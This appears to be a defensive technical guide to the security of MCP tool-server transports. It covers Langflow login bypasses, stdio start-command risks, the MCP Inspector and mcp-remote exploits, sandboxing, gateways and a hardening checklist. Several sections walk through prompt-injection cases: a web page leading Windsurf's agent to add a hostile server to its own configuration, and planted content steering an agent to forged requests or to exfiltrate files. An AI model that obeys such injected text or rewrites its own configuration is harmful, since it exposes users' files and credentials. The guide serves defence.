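Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, and can expose those workflows to other agents as MCP tools. It has a login, but several flaws in 2026 let people without an account bypass it. IBM handles the project's vulnerability reports.

| Published | Flaw | Account needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | CVE-2026-9103: automatic login gives anyone an administrator's token | No | 1.10.1 |
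| 21 August | CVE-2026-18891: the MCP login check skips the default setting | No | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October | CVE-2026-93680: authentication bypass | No | 1.13.0 |
| 28 October | CVE-2026-110186: attackers can run code | No | 1.13.0 |
| 3 December | CVE-2026-127067: users' files and workflows' files can be confused | Yes | 1.13.1 |

The July flaw came from Langflow's automatic login, a feature meant for developers working on their own machines. It signs the user in as an administrator without a password. As Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains, the server gave the same long-lived administrator token to anyone who could reach it over the network. The setting was on by default until version 1.13.0, despite a comment in Langflow's code that it "should only be used in development environments".

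The August flaw was specific to MCP. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* traces it to the function that decided when a caller needed an API key. The function had a list of settings that required a key, but the default setting, `none`, wasn't on it, so Langflow treated a caller who sent no key as the administrator. This happened only over the networked transports, and only when the MCP Composer component was switched on. IBM describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier one.

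In October, IBM published a bulletin on four more flaws, two of them rated 9.8 out of 10 and exploitable without an account. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to the bulletin, attackers could use one flaw to run code through "model context protocol tool enumeration", which means asking the server for its list of tools. A server that requires a login for tool calls but lets anyone list its tools may therefore also be unsafe.

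The security-testing framework Metasploit already has a public module for the authentication bypass. The module connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the tools, but doesn't run any code. Its author tested it with automatic login on, and IBM doesn't say whether turning automatic login off protects a server. IBM offers no workaround, so operators need to update. They should skip version 1.13.0, because Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) reports that it still has the December flaw, which any logged-in user could exploit to read or change data.

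Attackers have exploited some of Langflow's flaws, unlike most of those reported in MCP servers. On 30 October, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed six earlier Langflow flaws, but neither of the two critical ones from October. According to Intruder, the latest of the six, CVE-2026-9198, combines the automatic login from July with another flaw that lets attackers run Python code.

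Langflow's developers fixed login bypasses one at a time, and IBM's October bulletin again describes one of the flaws as an incomplete fix. A safer design checks every request for a valid credential in one place, before any other code handles it, and refuses requests without one. If a developer then forgets a setting, as happened with `none`, the server locks out a legitimate user instead of giving a stranger administrator access.

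## What the standard-input-output transport removes and what it leaves

A tool server that communicates only through standard input and output (stdio) doesn't open a network port, which rules out most attacks over the network. The transport doesn't limit what the server can do on the user's machine, and an attacker who can change the command that starts the server can run any program there.

### From a configuration file to a running server

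The user, or an installer acting for them, adds the server to the client's configuration file. An entry for the train server might look like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "trains": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["train_server.py"],
    "env": {"TRAIN_API_KEY": "..."}}}}
```

The client then does the following:

1. It asks the operating system for pipes, which are one-way channels between processes. The server needs one for input and one for output, and usually gets a third for error messages.
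2. It starts the command as a child process, normally under the user's own account, and connects the pipes to it.
3. It writes each request to the input pipe as one line of JSON. A message can't contain a line break, so a line break always marks the end of a message.
4. It reads the server's messages from the output pipe, also one per line.
5. When it no longer needs the server, it closes the input pipe. The server should then exit, and if it doesn't, the client ends the process by force.

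Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) forbids the server to write anything but MCP messages to standard output, because the client would try to read a stray debugging line as a message. Logs go to standard error. If the client crashes, the operating system closes the client's end of the pipes, and a correctly written server then exits.

MCP's authorization rules don't apply to stdio. According to the API company Zuplo, a stdio server should take its credentials from the environment, a set of named values that a process receives when it starts. In the example, `TRAIN_API_KEY` identifies the user to the train company. The server doesn't need to check the client's identity, so it doesn't use the key for that.

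Passing a key to the server through an environment variable is convenient, but the key often sits in the configuration file as plain text, where any program with the user's rights can read it. The server, as a child process, also inherits the client's other environment variables unless the client removes them, so a server for train information could receive a key that the user set for a cloud account.

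### Who can write to the pipes

An ordinary pipe has no network address. A process normally gets access to one by creating it or by inheriting it from the process that did. Several of the attacks on networked servers therefore don't work:

| Attack | Why it fails over stdio |
|---|---|
| Scanning the internet or an office network for servers | The server has no listening port |
| Sending a tool call from a web page, with or without DNS rebinding | A page can make the browser open network connections but not write to another program's pipe |
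| Guessing or stealing a session ID | Each process has one client, so there is no ID |
| Naming one tool in the header and another in the body | The messages have no headers |

The pipes offer less protection from other programs on the same machine. On Linux, for example, a program running under the same account can often open another process's pipes or attach a debugger to that process. The Model Context Protocol recommends stdio as a way to let only the client access a local server, but stdio can't ensure this if malicious software already has the user's rights. However, such software could also read the user's files directly, so access to the pipes gives it little more.

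The table also applies only if the server communicates solely through its pipes. A stdio server can open a network port as well, for example to serve a status page, and that port needs the same protection as any other. Users can check for this in the operating system's list of listening ports.

### Forged requests from the user's own network

An attacker can still use prompt injection to make a stdio server with a URL-fetching tool send forged requests. These requests come from the user's machine, so they can reach the same targets as forged requests from a desktop client. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on forged login requests lists an administration page at 192.168.1.1 and a Redis database on localhost as examples of such targets.

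The browser's new restrictions on local requests don't cover requests from the tool server. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for an agent to open the router's address. Chrome would stop the page's own script from contacting the router without permission, but the tool server runs outside the browser and needs no such permission. A request from the tool server would usually also pass the `Origin` and `Host` checks of another server on the same laptop, because its headers look like those of a desktop client.

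What the attacker gains depends on the service. A router usually requires a password before it shows its settings, but a developer's test database may not require one.

A server that fetches URLs therefore needs the same address checks over stdio as over HTTP. These checks matter more on a laptop in one respect, because few people route their laptop's traffic through an egress proxy that would block requests the checks miss.

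### The user's files and keys

The server can usually read and change whatever the user can. On a developer's machine, this includes source code, passwords saved in configuration files and SSH keys that give access to other machines. The maintainers' security policy warns that the client and server might have the same privileges and that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the server.

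A malicious server can use this access as soon as it starts. A benign server can also misuse it if a prompt injection leads the model to pass the server the path of a private file. Many servers have a setting that restricts them to one folder, but the server's own code enforces this restriction and can have flaws.

The Git server in MCP's reference collection had a flaw in its `--repository` option, which is meant to restrict the server to a single project. Git allows a project to contain a small file called `.git` that points to data stored elsewhere. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that, until version 2026.10.28, a nested file of this kind let the server out of the permitted folder. People who start the server through uvx, a program that downloads and runs Python packages, should check their version, because uvx may reuse an older copy.

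According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers consider a vulnerability report about a client and its stdio server out of scope if the only effect is that one can crash or block the other. The client already controls the server's process, and the server can already run code. The report is in scope if a remote transport also reaches the flawed code or if the flaw lets a server escape a sandbox.

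### Whoever controls the start command

In the official Python development kit (SDK), the client describes a stdio server with a structure called `StdioServerParameters`. The security firm Cantina points out that its `command` field names a program to run. The SDK can't check whether that program is a tool server without starting it. If it isn't one, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

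This is dangerous when someone other than the user can choose the command. It seems harmless on a personal computer, because a user who can edit the configuration could also type the command into a terminal.

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published research on this problem, based on more than 30 reports to software makers. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four routes by which an outsider could set the command:

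| Route | Examples | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A web application's settings | Langflow, LiteLLM, Bisheng | The application ran whatever start command a visitor entered |
| A permitted program | Flowise, Upsonic | The application permitted only certain programs, but some of them could start others |
| Prompt injection | Windsurf | The agent could edit its own MCP configuration |
| An altered request | Letta, DocsGPT | The settings page offered only networked transports, but the server behind it also accepted stdio |

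Some of these attacks need an account. LiteLLM required one, and version 1.83.7 fixes its flaw. Bisheng also required one but let anyone register.

An application can expose stdio unintentionally, as happened with Letta, a hosted platform for building agents. The developer had removed the stdio option from the settings page, so users could connect Letta only to networked servers there, but the server still accepted stdio. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the researchers changed the transport type to stdio in the request that tests a connection, and Letta's production server then ran their command. Letta has since fixed its hosted service.

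The attack on Langflow combined a start command with the automatic login that gave any visitor an administrator's token. OX Security found 915 Langflow installations on the public internet and reported the flaw on 11 January. The maintainers acknowledged it directly on 18 March. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the login step remained open for much longer because the first fixes only shortened the life of the token.

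Windsurf, an AI code editor, could be attacked without running a web server. A hostile site gave the user an ordinary-looking prompt to copy, then served different content when Windsurf fetched the page. That content led the agent to add a stdio server to its configuration, and the editor started the server immediately. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt. Windsurf was worse than the other editors tested because it changed its configuration file without requiring approval.

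### The dispute over responsibility

OX Security considers the start command a vulnerability in MCP itself. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that developers inherit the danger from the official SDKs, which neither check the command nor warn about it. The company suggested to Anthropic that the SDKs accept only commands from a list the developer prepares in advance, or only those in a server's manifest, a file that describes how to start the server. At the least, the SDKs could require developers to set an option called `allow_unsafe_command_execution` before running an arbitrary command.

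Anthropic declined. It replied that the start command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of the company. According to OX Security, Anthropic considers checking input the developer's job. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used toolkits, gave similar answers. Cursor, another code editor, replied that the user must accept any change to the configuration file.

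OX Security had contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic no longer owned MCP alone by then, because it had donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December. The maintainers' current security policy doesn't mention OX Security, but its position on stdio agrees with Anthropic's.

Anthropic is right that starting a program is the purpose of this interface. A desktop client has to let its user run servers that the SDK's developers have never heard of. OX Security itself demonstrated that a list of permitted program names wouldn't be safe. Flowise permitted only a few programs and stripped special characters, but one permitted program, npx, has an option that runs any other command. A safe list would also have to specify the exact arguments, and users could then run only servers that somebody had approved beforehand.

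OX Security's evidence is nevertheless hard to dismiss. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and the affected applications came from many unrelated teams. When this many developers pass a visitor's input to the same function, its danger probably isn't clear enough. The proposed option would have helped and taken little work to add. It wouldn't check anything, and some developers would switch it on without thinking, but it would give reviewers a phrase to search for and make a forgotten code path like Letta's fail by default.

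OX Security's figures overstate the problem, however. The company cites more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. But a program isn't vulnerable to this attack if its developer wrote the start command into the code, however often people download it. OX Security's own example of intended use is such a program. The flyingpenguin post describes 7,374 servers as confirmed vulnerable, whereas OX Security's statement describes its 7,000 only as publicly accessible.

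Developers can avoid the flaw without settling the dispute. A web application that lets visitors add tool servers should refuse stdio on the server side, or let visitors choose only from complete commands that the operator has written. Some companies told OX Security that they deliberately let visitors run commands in a sandbox. OX Security accepts that this protects other customers' data but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

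### MCP Inspector: a port in front of stdio

Some proxies accept network requests and pass them to a stdio server. The server normally has no need to check who is calling, so it treats every request from the proxy as coming from its own client. The proxy therefore needs all the protections of a networked server. If it can also start servers, anyone who can send it a request may be able to run programs on the machine.

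MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy on the same machine. The page can't start a process, so it sends the proxy a start command over HTTP. The proxy then launches the server and relays messages between the server and the page.

NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) records that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, so requests from anywhere could start commands over stdio. GitHub rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains how a hostile website could exploit it:

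1. A developer starts the Inspector, perhaps without noticing, because the Python SDK's `mcp dev` command launches it automatically.
2. While it is running, the developer opens the hostile site.
3. The site's script sends a request to the proxy's port, with a start command in the address.
4. The proxy runs the command with the developer's rights.

The same-origin policy didn't stop the attack, because the script didn't have to read the response and a plain GET doesn't trigger a preflight request. Lumelsky, of the security company Oligo, directed the attack to 0.0.0.0, which reached the developer's own machine and which browsers didn't block at the time. DNS rebinding also worked.

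The security company Tenable writes that visiting a malicious site was enough, "with no other prerequisites", but the Inspector also had to be running. Developers don't keep it open all day, but they read a lot of web pages while testing, and the tool had more than 38,000 downloads a week.

Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counted 560 installations that were directly reachable from the public internet, but it did not have their version numbers, so it is unknown how many were vulnerable.

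In version 0.14.1, the proxy generates a random token when it starts and refuses requests without it, which stops both strangers and web pages. It also checks the request's origin, which would stop a web page even if the token leaked. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the text of the 13 June advisory, credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Lumelsky reported the flaw on 18 April and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March, so developers who used the Inspector were at risk for at least eleven weeks after Anthropic first heard of the flaw.

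A token doesn't help if the attacker's script runs inside the Inspector's own page, where it can read the token and has the right origin. In an attack described in the official guidance, a malicious tool server gives the page a login address that begins with `javascript:`, and the page runs it as a script instead of opening a website. The script then sends the proxy a start command. Web-based clients should therefore accept only HTTP and HTTPS login addresses and use a content security policy, a header that tells the browser which scripts it may run. The guidance also recommends that proxies sandbox the servers they start and ask for further approval before dangerous commands.

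A developer who only needs to connect two programs on one machine can often avoid using a network port. MCP's line-by-line messages also work over a Unix domain socket, a channel that appears as a file. The file's permissions control which users can connect, and a web page can't open the socket.

### mcp-remote: a remote server behind stdio

A bridge can also work in the other direction. When the first remote MCP servers appeared, many desktop clients supported only stdio. The open-source program mcp-remote let them connect to remote servers. The client starts it like any local server, and it forwards the client's messages over HTTP.

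With mcp-remote, a remote server looks local to the client, but its messages and login addresses may come from a stranger's machine. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) gives CVE-2025-6514, which affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, a CVSS score of 9.6.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the attack:

1. The user adds a malicious server's address, and the client starts mcp-remote.
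2. The server asks for a login and supplies the address of a login page.
3. mcp-remote passes that address to a software library that opens the user's browser.
4. On Windows, the library puts the address into a command for PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, which runs the part that the attacker wrote as a command.

The bridge opened the address by itself, so the user didn't have to log in or call a tool. On macOS and Linux, the library didn't use a command interpreter, so an attacker could start a program but had only limited control over its arguments.

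Even a connection to a legitimate server was unsafe if it used plain HTTP, because an attacker on the same network could replace the server's answer. JFrog considers this likely inside offices, where people tend to trust local servers and connect to them without encryption.

Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw. MCP's guidance now forbids clients from using shell commands to open login addresses and requires them to reject every scheme except HTTP and HTTPS. Both rules are necessary because a scheme check would have caught the invented scheme that gave JFrog full control, but JFrog also got PowerShell to start a program from inside an ordinary HTTP address.

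Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop can now connect to remote servers directly, so fewer people need the bridge. Those who still have it in an old configuration file should check its version.

### What consent and sandboxing limit

Clients can ask the user before they start a server, and they can restrict the server once it runs:

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the exact command | Servers that a link or a prompt injection adds silently | Harmful code behind an ordinary-looking command |
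| Access to chosen folders only | Theft of SSH keys and other private files | Misuse of the files in those folders |
| No access to local addresses | Forged requests into the home or office | Sending data to public websites |
| No network access | Sending data out directly | Text that makes the model send data with another tool |
| A minimal environment | Theft of keys for other services | Misuse of the server's own key |

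#### Asking before launch

Many clients let the user install a server by clicking a link. The official guidance requires these clients to show the full command, including arguments, warn that it will run code on the user's machine, and run it only after the user explicitly approves. They should also highlight suspicious parts, such as a command that runs with administrator rights or opens the folder with the user's SSH keys.

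The dialog helps most when the command itself looks suspicious. It can't show what a package contains, so a command that downloads and runs a malicious package may look like one for a legitimate package. A package can also change between server starts, though users can reduce this risk by naming an exact version in the command. A listing in a public directory is weak evidence of safety, since OX Security got a malicious test entry into 9 of the 11 directories it tried.

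When a client asks for approval, it should ask about the new start command, and ask again whenever that command changes. OX Security found that several code editors instead asked the user to allow a change to the configuration file, without making sure the user knew what the change would do.

#### Restricting the running server

The guidance recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with few permissions by default and let the user grant more, such as access to one folder. Clients are not required to do this, so users may have to set up the restrictions themselves.

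Containers work with stdio because the client can start the container program as its child process. This entry gives a note-taking server read-only access to one folder and no network:

```json
{"command": "docker",
 "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i", "--network", "none",
          "--mount",
          "type=bind,src=/home/ana/notes,dst=/notes,readonly",
          "notes-server:1.4.2"]}
```

The `-i` option keeps the input pipe open, and the container needs no port. If the model calls this server to read Ana's SSH key, the server can't find the file, even if its own path checks have bugs. A similar restriction on the reference Git server would have kept it inside the project folder despite its flaw.

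A server that needs the internet can't use `none`, so its network rules should block private addresses and, if possible, allow only the sites it needs. Each further permission brings back part of the risk. A mail server, for example, needs the key to the user's mailbox, and no sandbox can prevent the server from misusing that key without also preventing it from doing its job.

The restrictions also don't apply to the model. The note-taking server can't contact anybody, but one of its notes may contain instructions that lead the model to send the other notes through a different server. Users therefore still need to read tool calls before approving them.

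The configuration file in this example also holds the sandbox settings, so someone who can edit the start command can remove `--network none` or mount the whole disk. A sandbox that the client imposes on every stdio server avoids this weakness if the agent can't edit the client's settings. Until clients do this by default, the configuration file needs as much protection as the programs it can start, and an agent shouldn't be able to write to it without the user's approval.

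## What is gained and lost by adding a networked transport

A networked transport lets many people use one tool server from any device. The operator can also update the server, log its activity and store its credentials in one place. But the operator must then identify every caller, keep users' data separate and watch for abuse. Whether switching to a networked transport improves security depends largely on which credentials the local version kept on users' machines.

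### What stdio can't offer

A web page or phone app can't start a program on the user's laptop, so it can't use a stdio server there. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends remote servers as the only configuration that works across web, mobile and cloud-hosted agents. It also cites growth in monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, from 100 million at the start of 2026 to more than 300 million in April. The kits support both transports, so these figures don't show how many developers chose the networked one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in remote servers because it sells hosted agents that benefit from them, but its point about reach is correct.

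A shared server is also easier to update, because its operator installs a security fix once, while every user of a stdio server has to install it separately. But a faulty or malicious update to a shared server reaches all its users at once.

A shared server can log every user's tool calls. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of each result. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also recommends recording the prompt that led to each call. The server normally can't supply the prompt, because the host keeps the conversation. An investigator who wants to know why a model deleted a record therefore needs the host's logs as well. Logs with exact parameters may contain customers' private data, so they need protection.

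Finally, a shared server can hold the password or key for the service behind it, so users no longer need a copy in a configuration file. Anthropic's vaults do something similar for hosted agents. The user registers their OAuth tokens once, and the platform adds the right token to each connection and renews it. The provider then stores that user's tokens along with many other people's.

### What the operator has to add

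A shared server needs isolation between its users as well as a login. Over stdio, each user has a separate process, so any data the server keeps belongs to one person. Suppose a ticket tool stores the latest search in a variable so that the model can request more results. On a shared server, Alice searches, Bob searches a moment later, and Alice's request for more results returns Bob's tickets. A developer who is the only user during testing won't see this.

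The Coalition for Secure AI cites a case from May 2025, when an isolation flaw at the work-management company Asana mixed data between organisations. The flaw affected up to 1,000 enterprises, though this figure doesn't show how many had data that others saw. The Coalition recommends role-based permissions and a separate encryption key for each customer. Separate keys help only if the server chooses the key based on the caller's verified identity, because otherwise it could still decrypt the wrong customer's data.

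One user can also slow down a shared server for everybody or run up its bills for paid services. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices*, which covers a server for Vault, the company's password and key store, recommends request limits for the whole server and for each session. The July 2026 revision of MCP has no protocol sessions, so operators should replace the per-session limit with a per-user one.

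### Which attacks each arrangement leaves

Several options lie between stdio and a public server. In the table below, "removed" means the attack has no route, "reduced" means the attacker needs something more or gains less, and "present" means the option itself doesn't prevent the attack.

The Unix socket in the table is in a directory that only its owner can open, and it carries the same line-by-line messages as stdio. The loopback server requires a random token with every request. The private and public servers have no login or header checks, so those columns show the effect of network position alone.

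| Attack | stdio | Unix domain socket | Loopback HTTP with a token | Private-network HTTP | Public HTTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by tool argument | Present: prompt injection can supply the address | Present: same reason | Present: same reason | Present: anyone on the network can also supply it | Present: anyone on the internet can also supply it |
| Forgery by discovery | Removed: the client looks up no login addresses | Removed: same reason | Reduced: the token is preset, but a client may still follow a login address | Reduced: the attacker must control an internal server | Present: anyone can set up a malicious server |
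| Session hijacking | Removed: one client per process | Removed: the connection identifies the client | Reduced: a thief also needs the token | Present on older revisions: IDs can leak to colleagues | Present on older revisions: anyone with an ID can use it |
| DNS rebinding | Removed: no port | Removed: web pages can't open the socket | Reduced: a page may reach the port but lacks the token | Present: employees' browsers are inside the network | Reduced: attackers gain little, as they can connect directly |
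| Unauthenticated calls | Removed: no address to call | Reduced: other accounts can't connect, but the user's own programs can | Removed: the server refuses calls without the token | Present: anyone on the network can call | Present: anyone on the internet can call |
| Hostile start command | Present: the client's settings name a program to run | Reduced: the client may only need to connect, but some need an adapter | Reduced: the client stores an address, but something must start the server | Removed: the client stores only an address | Removed: same reason |

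No arrangement removes forgery by tool argument, because a server can fail to check an address on any transport.

The last row covers only the connection to the server in question. If a client also supports stdio, an attacker may still be able to add a hostile entry to its settings.

A misconfigured firewall also makes a private network less private than the table suggests. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found on the public internet was supposed to be an internal service.

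### Unix domain sockets

The README of *codex-stdio-to-uds*, an adapter for OpenAI's Codex coding agent, gives two reasons to use a Unix domain socket for MCP. First, the socket can belong to a long-running process, as an HTTP server's port can. For example, a server that takes a minute to load a large code index can load it once and serve several agents. Second, the socket appears as a file, so file permissions can restrict who connects.

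The operating system enforces the permissions. According to Arch Linux's copy of the Linux manual, a program needs write permission on the socket file to connect, and the directory's permissions also apply. phpMan's copy, *unix(7)*, warns that some systems, such as older BSDs, ignore the socket's own permissions, and advises against relying on them in portable programs.

Developers should therefore put the socket in a directory that only its owner can open. The program in Docs.rs' *travelagent 1.11.0* does this and also restricts the socket file to its owner. The directory also protects the socket just after it is created, before the program tightens the file's permissions.

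A team that shares a machine can open the socket to a group of accounts instead. All of them pass the same permission check, so if users have different rights, the server has to find out which account is calling. On Linux, the operating system can identify the account that opened the connection.

MCP treats a Unix domain socket as a custom transport, so clients don't have to support it. MCP recommends that developers of custom transports reuse the stdio message format and document how connections start and how clients cancel requests. A client that supports only stdio can launch the Codex adapter, which relays messages to the socket, but the client then needs a start command again. The Codex README notes that Rust's standard library doesn't support Unix domain sockets on Windows.

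Some libraries send HTTP through the socket instead. Docs.rs' *tower-mcp 0.12.0* describes one that reuses all its HTTP code, including the code for sessions. A server built this way still has no network port, but if several users share the socket, it can have the same session flaws as any other HTTP server.

### A token on loopback

A client that supports only HTTP can connect to a server on 127.0.0.1. Every account on the machine can reach that address, so the server needs a token:

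1. When it starts, the server generates a long random token and saves it in a file that only the user can read.
2. The client reads the token and sends it in the `Authorization` header of every request.
3. The server compares the token before it does anything else and answers with a 401 if it is missing or wrong.

The developer tool Pipekit uses stdio unless the user selects HTTP. With HTTP, it listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and requires a token with every request. It refuses to listen on any other address unless the user adds the `--allow-remote` option, so a mistyped address alone can't expose the server to the office network.

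Pipekit accepts the token as a command-line option or from an environment variable. The variable is better on a shared machine, where other users can often see the options of running commands.

Another user's program could also take over the port while the server is off and collect the token from the next client that connects. A socket in an owner-only directory prevents this, so it is preferable on machines with several users. Neither option protects against malicious software running under the user's own account, since such software can read the token or open the socket.

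### Gateways

A gateway is a server between the clients and several tool servers. Users log in to the gateway, which checks whether they may use a tool, records the call and forwards it. The operator can keep the tool servers on a network that only the gateway can reach, so an old server without a login is no longer open to the whole office. If staff can still connect to that server directly, they can bypass the gateway's rules and logs.

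The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using gateways to centralise logging. Gateways can also route calls using the headers that MCP added in July 2026. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the client copies a database tool's `region` argument into a header, which a gateway could use to send the query to a server in that region. The NSA is more cautious and describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, especially for sensitive data.

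A gateway shouldn't forward the user's token, because the tool server must refuse tokens issued for another service. The Coalition recommends token exchange, in which the gateway sends the user's token to the login service and receives a new one for the tool server, with only the permissions needed there. The new token can still identify the user, so the tool server can apply the user's rights and record their name.

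Many gateways also store logins for the services behind the tools. If 200 people each connect 10 services through one gateway, it may hold 2,000 logins. An attacker who takes over the gateway could use all of these logins, change the gateway's rules and delete its logs. The Coalition warns that MCP servers with many stored credentials are "high-value targets", and this applies to gateways too. Operators can limit the damage by using short-lived tokens, storing keys in a separate secrets service and sending logs to a machine that the gateway can't modify.

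#### Borrowed consent

A gateway can also let an attacker exploit an approval that a user gave earlier. Model Context Protocol calls this the confused deputy problem. It can arise when the gateway uses one client ID for all its users at another company's login service:

1. Alice connects her account through the gateway. The login service stores a cookie in her browser that records her approval of the gateway.
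2. An attacker registers a client with the gateway, gives their own website as its callback address and sends Alice a link.
3. Alice opens the link. The login service sees the gateway's usual ID and the cookie, so it doesn't ask her again.
4. The gateway receives the approval and sends a login code to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses Alice's account through the gateway.

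Alice only has to open a link in this attack, whereas the victim of the callback attack on ordinary OAuth servers has to approve a request. MCP requires the gateway to show its own consent page for each new client before contacting the other login service. The page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the callback address.

#### Delays and time-outs

A gateway can interfere with slow tool calls. Some proxies hold back a server's progress messages and send them in batches, so MCP recommends a response header that turns this off. Many also close connections that have been idle for too long. Under the July 2026 rules, the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation. A gateway with a one-minute idle limit could therefore cancel a two-minute database export every time, and a client that retries would just restart the export. Operators should test their slowest tool through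 the gateway before users depend on it.

### Servers that ship both transports

Many tool servers support both stdio and HTTP, and a user can switch between them with a single option. Switching to HTTP is safe only if the HTTP mode has its own protections and every tool is still appropriate for a remote caller to use.

Defaults differ widely between tool servers. HashiCorp's Vault server uses stdio by default, and its HTTP mode blocks requests from other websites unless the operator has added those sites to an allowlist. HashiCorp recommends running the server only on the local machine and adding network and application controls before any remote use. It also tells each user to create their own token with minimal permissions instead of using a shared or administrator token.

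The mcp-atlassian server was much less protected, since its HTTP mode listened on every address without a login. According to GCVE's *GHSA-xjgw-4wvw-rgm4*, callers without their own credentials could also act through the server's stored Confluence account, which normally belongs to the only user when the server runs over stdio.

A later flaw in the same server involved a tool that takes a file path and attaches the file to a Confluence page or Jira ticket. GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026) explains that over stdio, the path refers to a file on the user's own machine, as the developer intended. Over HTTP, the server looks up the path on its own disk, so a caller could attach the server's files, or those of other customers, and then read them.

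Version 0.22.0 turns off the upload tools when the server uses a networked transport. SecureLayer7's *mcp-atlassian* argues that this is safer than restricting the path, because an attacker might bypass the restriction. Those who can't update can run the server over stdio for one user or switch it to read-only mode, which also disables unrelated tools. To restore uploads for remote users, the developer would have to let the client send the file's contents instead of a path.

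GitLab describes reading any path over stdio as intended behaviour. Stdio protects the tool from remote callers, but not from prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73498* (2026) points out that untrusted content could lead an agent to call the tool and reveal the server's credentials. The same kind of prompt injection could make a local agent attach the user's private files to a page that other people can read.

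Before enabling HTTP, developers should look for tools that use file paths, environment variables, stored logins or remembered results. These all refer to one user over stdio, but over HTTP they may refer to the server or to somebody else.

### Illustration: a ticket tool for 200 staff

Suppose a company has 200 support staff whose agents search a ticket database. Each laptop runs the tool over stdio, with a database password in its configuration file. The company wants to replace these copies with one HTTP service that staff log in to. The numbers here are invented, and the result depends on whether all staff share one password or have individual database accounts:

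| | stdio, shared password | stdio, individual accounts | Shared HTTP service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of database credentials | 200 copies of one password | 200 different passwords | 1 |
| User logins for the service | None | None | 200 |
| What one compromised laptop reaches | All tickets | That person's tickets | That person's tickets, until someone revokes the login |
| What a compromised tool service reaches | No shared service exists | No shared service exists | All tickets |
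| Installations to update | 200 | 200 | 1 |

With a shared password, the move is a clear improvement. If each of the 200 laptops independently has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes its files, the chance of at least one such compromise is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Any one compromise would expose the whole database. After the move, an attacker has to compromise the service itself to get the same access, and the company should be able to keep that risk far below 87% a year. It can also block connections from laptops to the database.

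With individual accounts, the trade is less favourable. A stolen laptop reaches only one person's tickets before and after the move, but the new server can read everyone's. Central updates and logs may still justify the move, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker can reach. The server could obtain a separate, short-lived database login for each user, which would keep the database's permission checks in place.

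The company should add the controls in this order and complete the first eight before the staff start using the service:

| Step | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite or disable tools that read the server's files or environment | Put a harmless marker file on the server and ask each file tool for it. None should return it. |
| 2 | Require a valid token on every request, including `tools/list` | Send no token, an expired one and one for another service. Each request should get a 401. |
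| 3 | Check the user's right to each ticket | Log in as two users from different teams and request each other's tickets, including at the same moment. The server should refuse. |
| 4 | Use HTTPS, limit the port to the company network, and check `Origin` and `Host` | Connect from the guest Wi-Fi, which should fail. From inside, send an unknown `Origin` and then an unknown `Host`. The server should refuse both. |
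| 5 | Limit the service's database account to the tables and operations it needs | Use that account to read an unrelated table. The database should refuse. |
| 6 | Allow outgoing connections only to the database, the login service and the log system | From the server, request the metadata address and a public website. Both should fail. |
| 7 | Limit requests per user | Exceed the limit with one account. A second account should still work normally. |
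| 8 | Log the user, tool, arguments and outcome, and send alerts for repeated refusals | Make several forbidden calls. They should appear under the right name and cause an alert. |
| 9 | Cancel the old database passwords and delete them from the laptops | Try an old password from a laptop. The database should refuse it. |

The login comes before the network limits because a compromised laptop is already on the company network. The ninth step is easy to forget because the new service works without it. Until the company completes this step, there are 201 copies of database credentials instead of 200, and a stolen laptop is as useful to an attacker as before.

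### What the guidance recommends

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends stdio for servers that run on the user's own machine. If developers use HTTP for these servers instead, the guidance is to restrict access with a token, a Unix domain socket or a similar channel between local programs.

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three arrangements:

- If the client and server run on the same machine, it "strongly" recommends stdio, because this rules out DNS rebinding, and says the server needs a sandbox. It considers the arrangement suitable for development and personal use but possibly too weak for production systems with sensitive data or several users.
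- If one organisation has its own remote server, the connection needs authentication and encryption. Clients should keep their tokens in the operating system's password store or a similar service, and companies should list the servers that staff may use.
- If several organisations share a server, its developer must keep their data apart. Customers should choose a server run by the company that already provides the service, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub.

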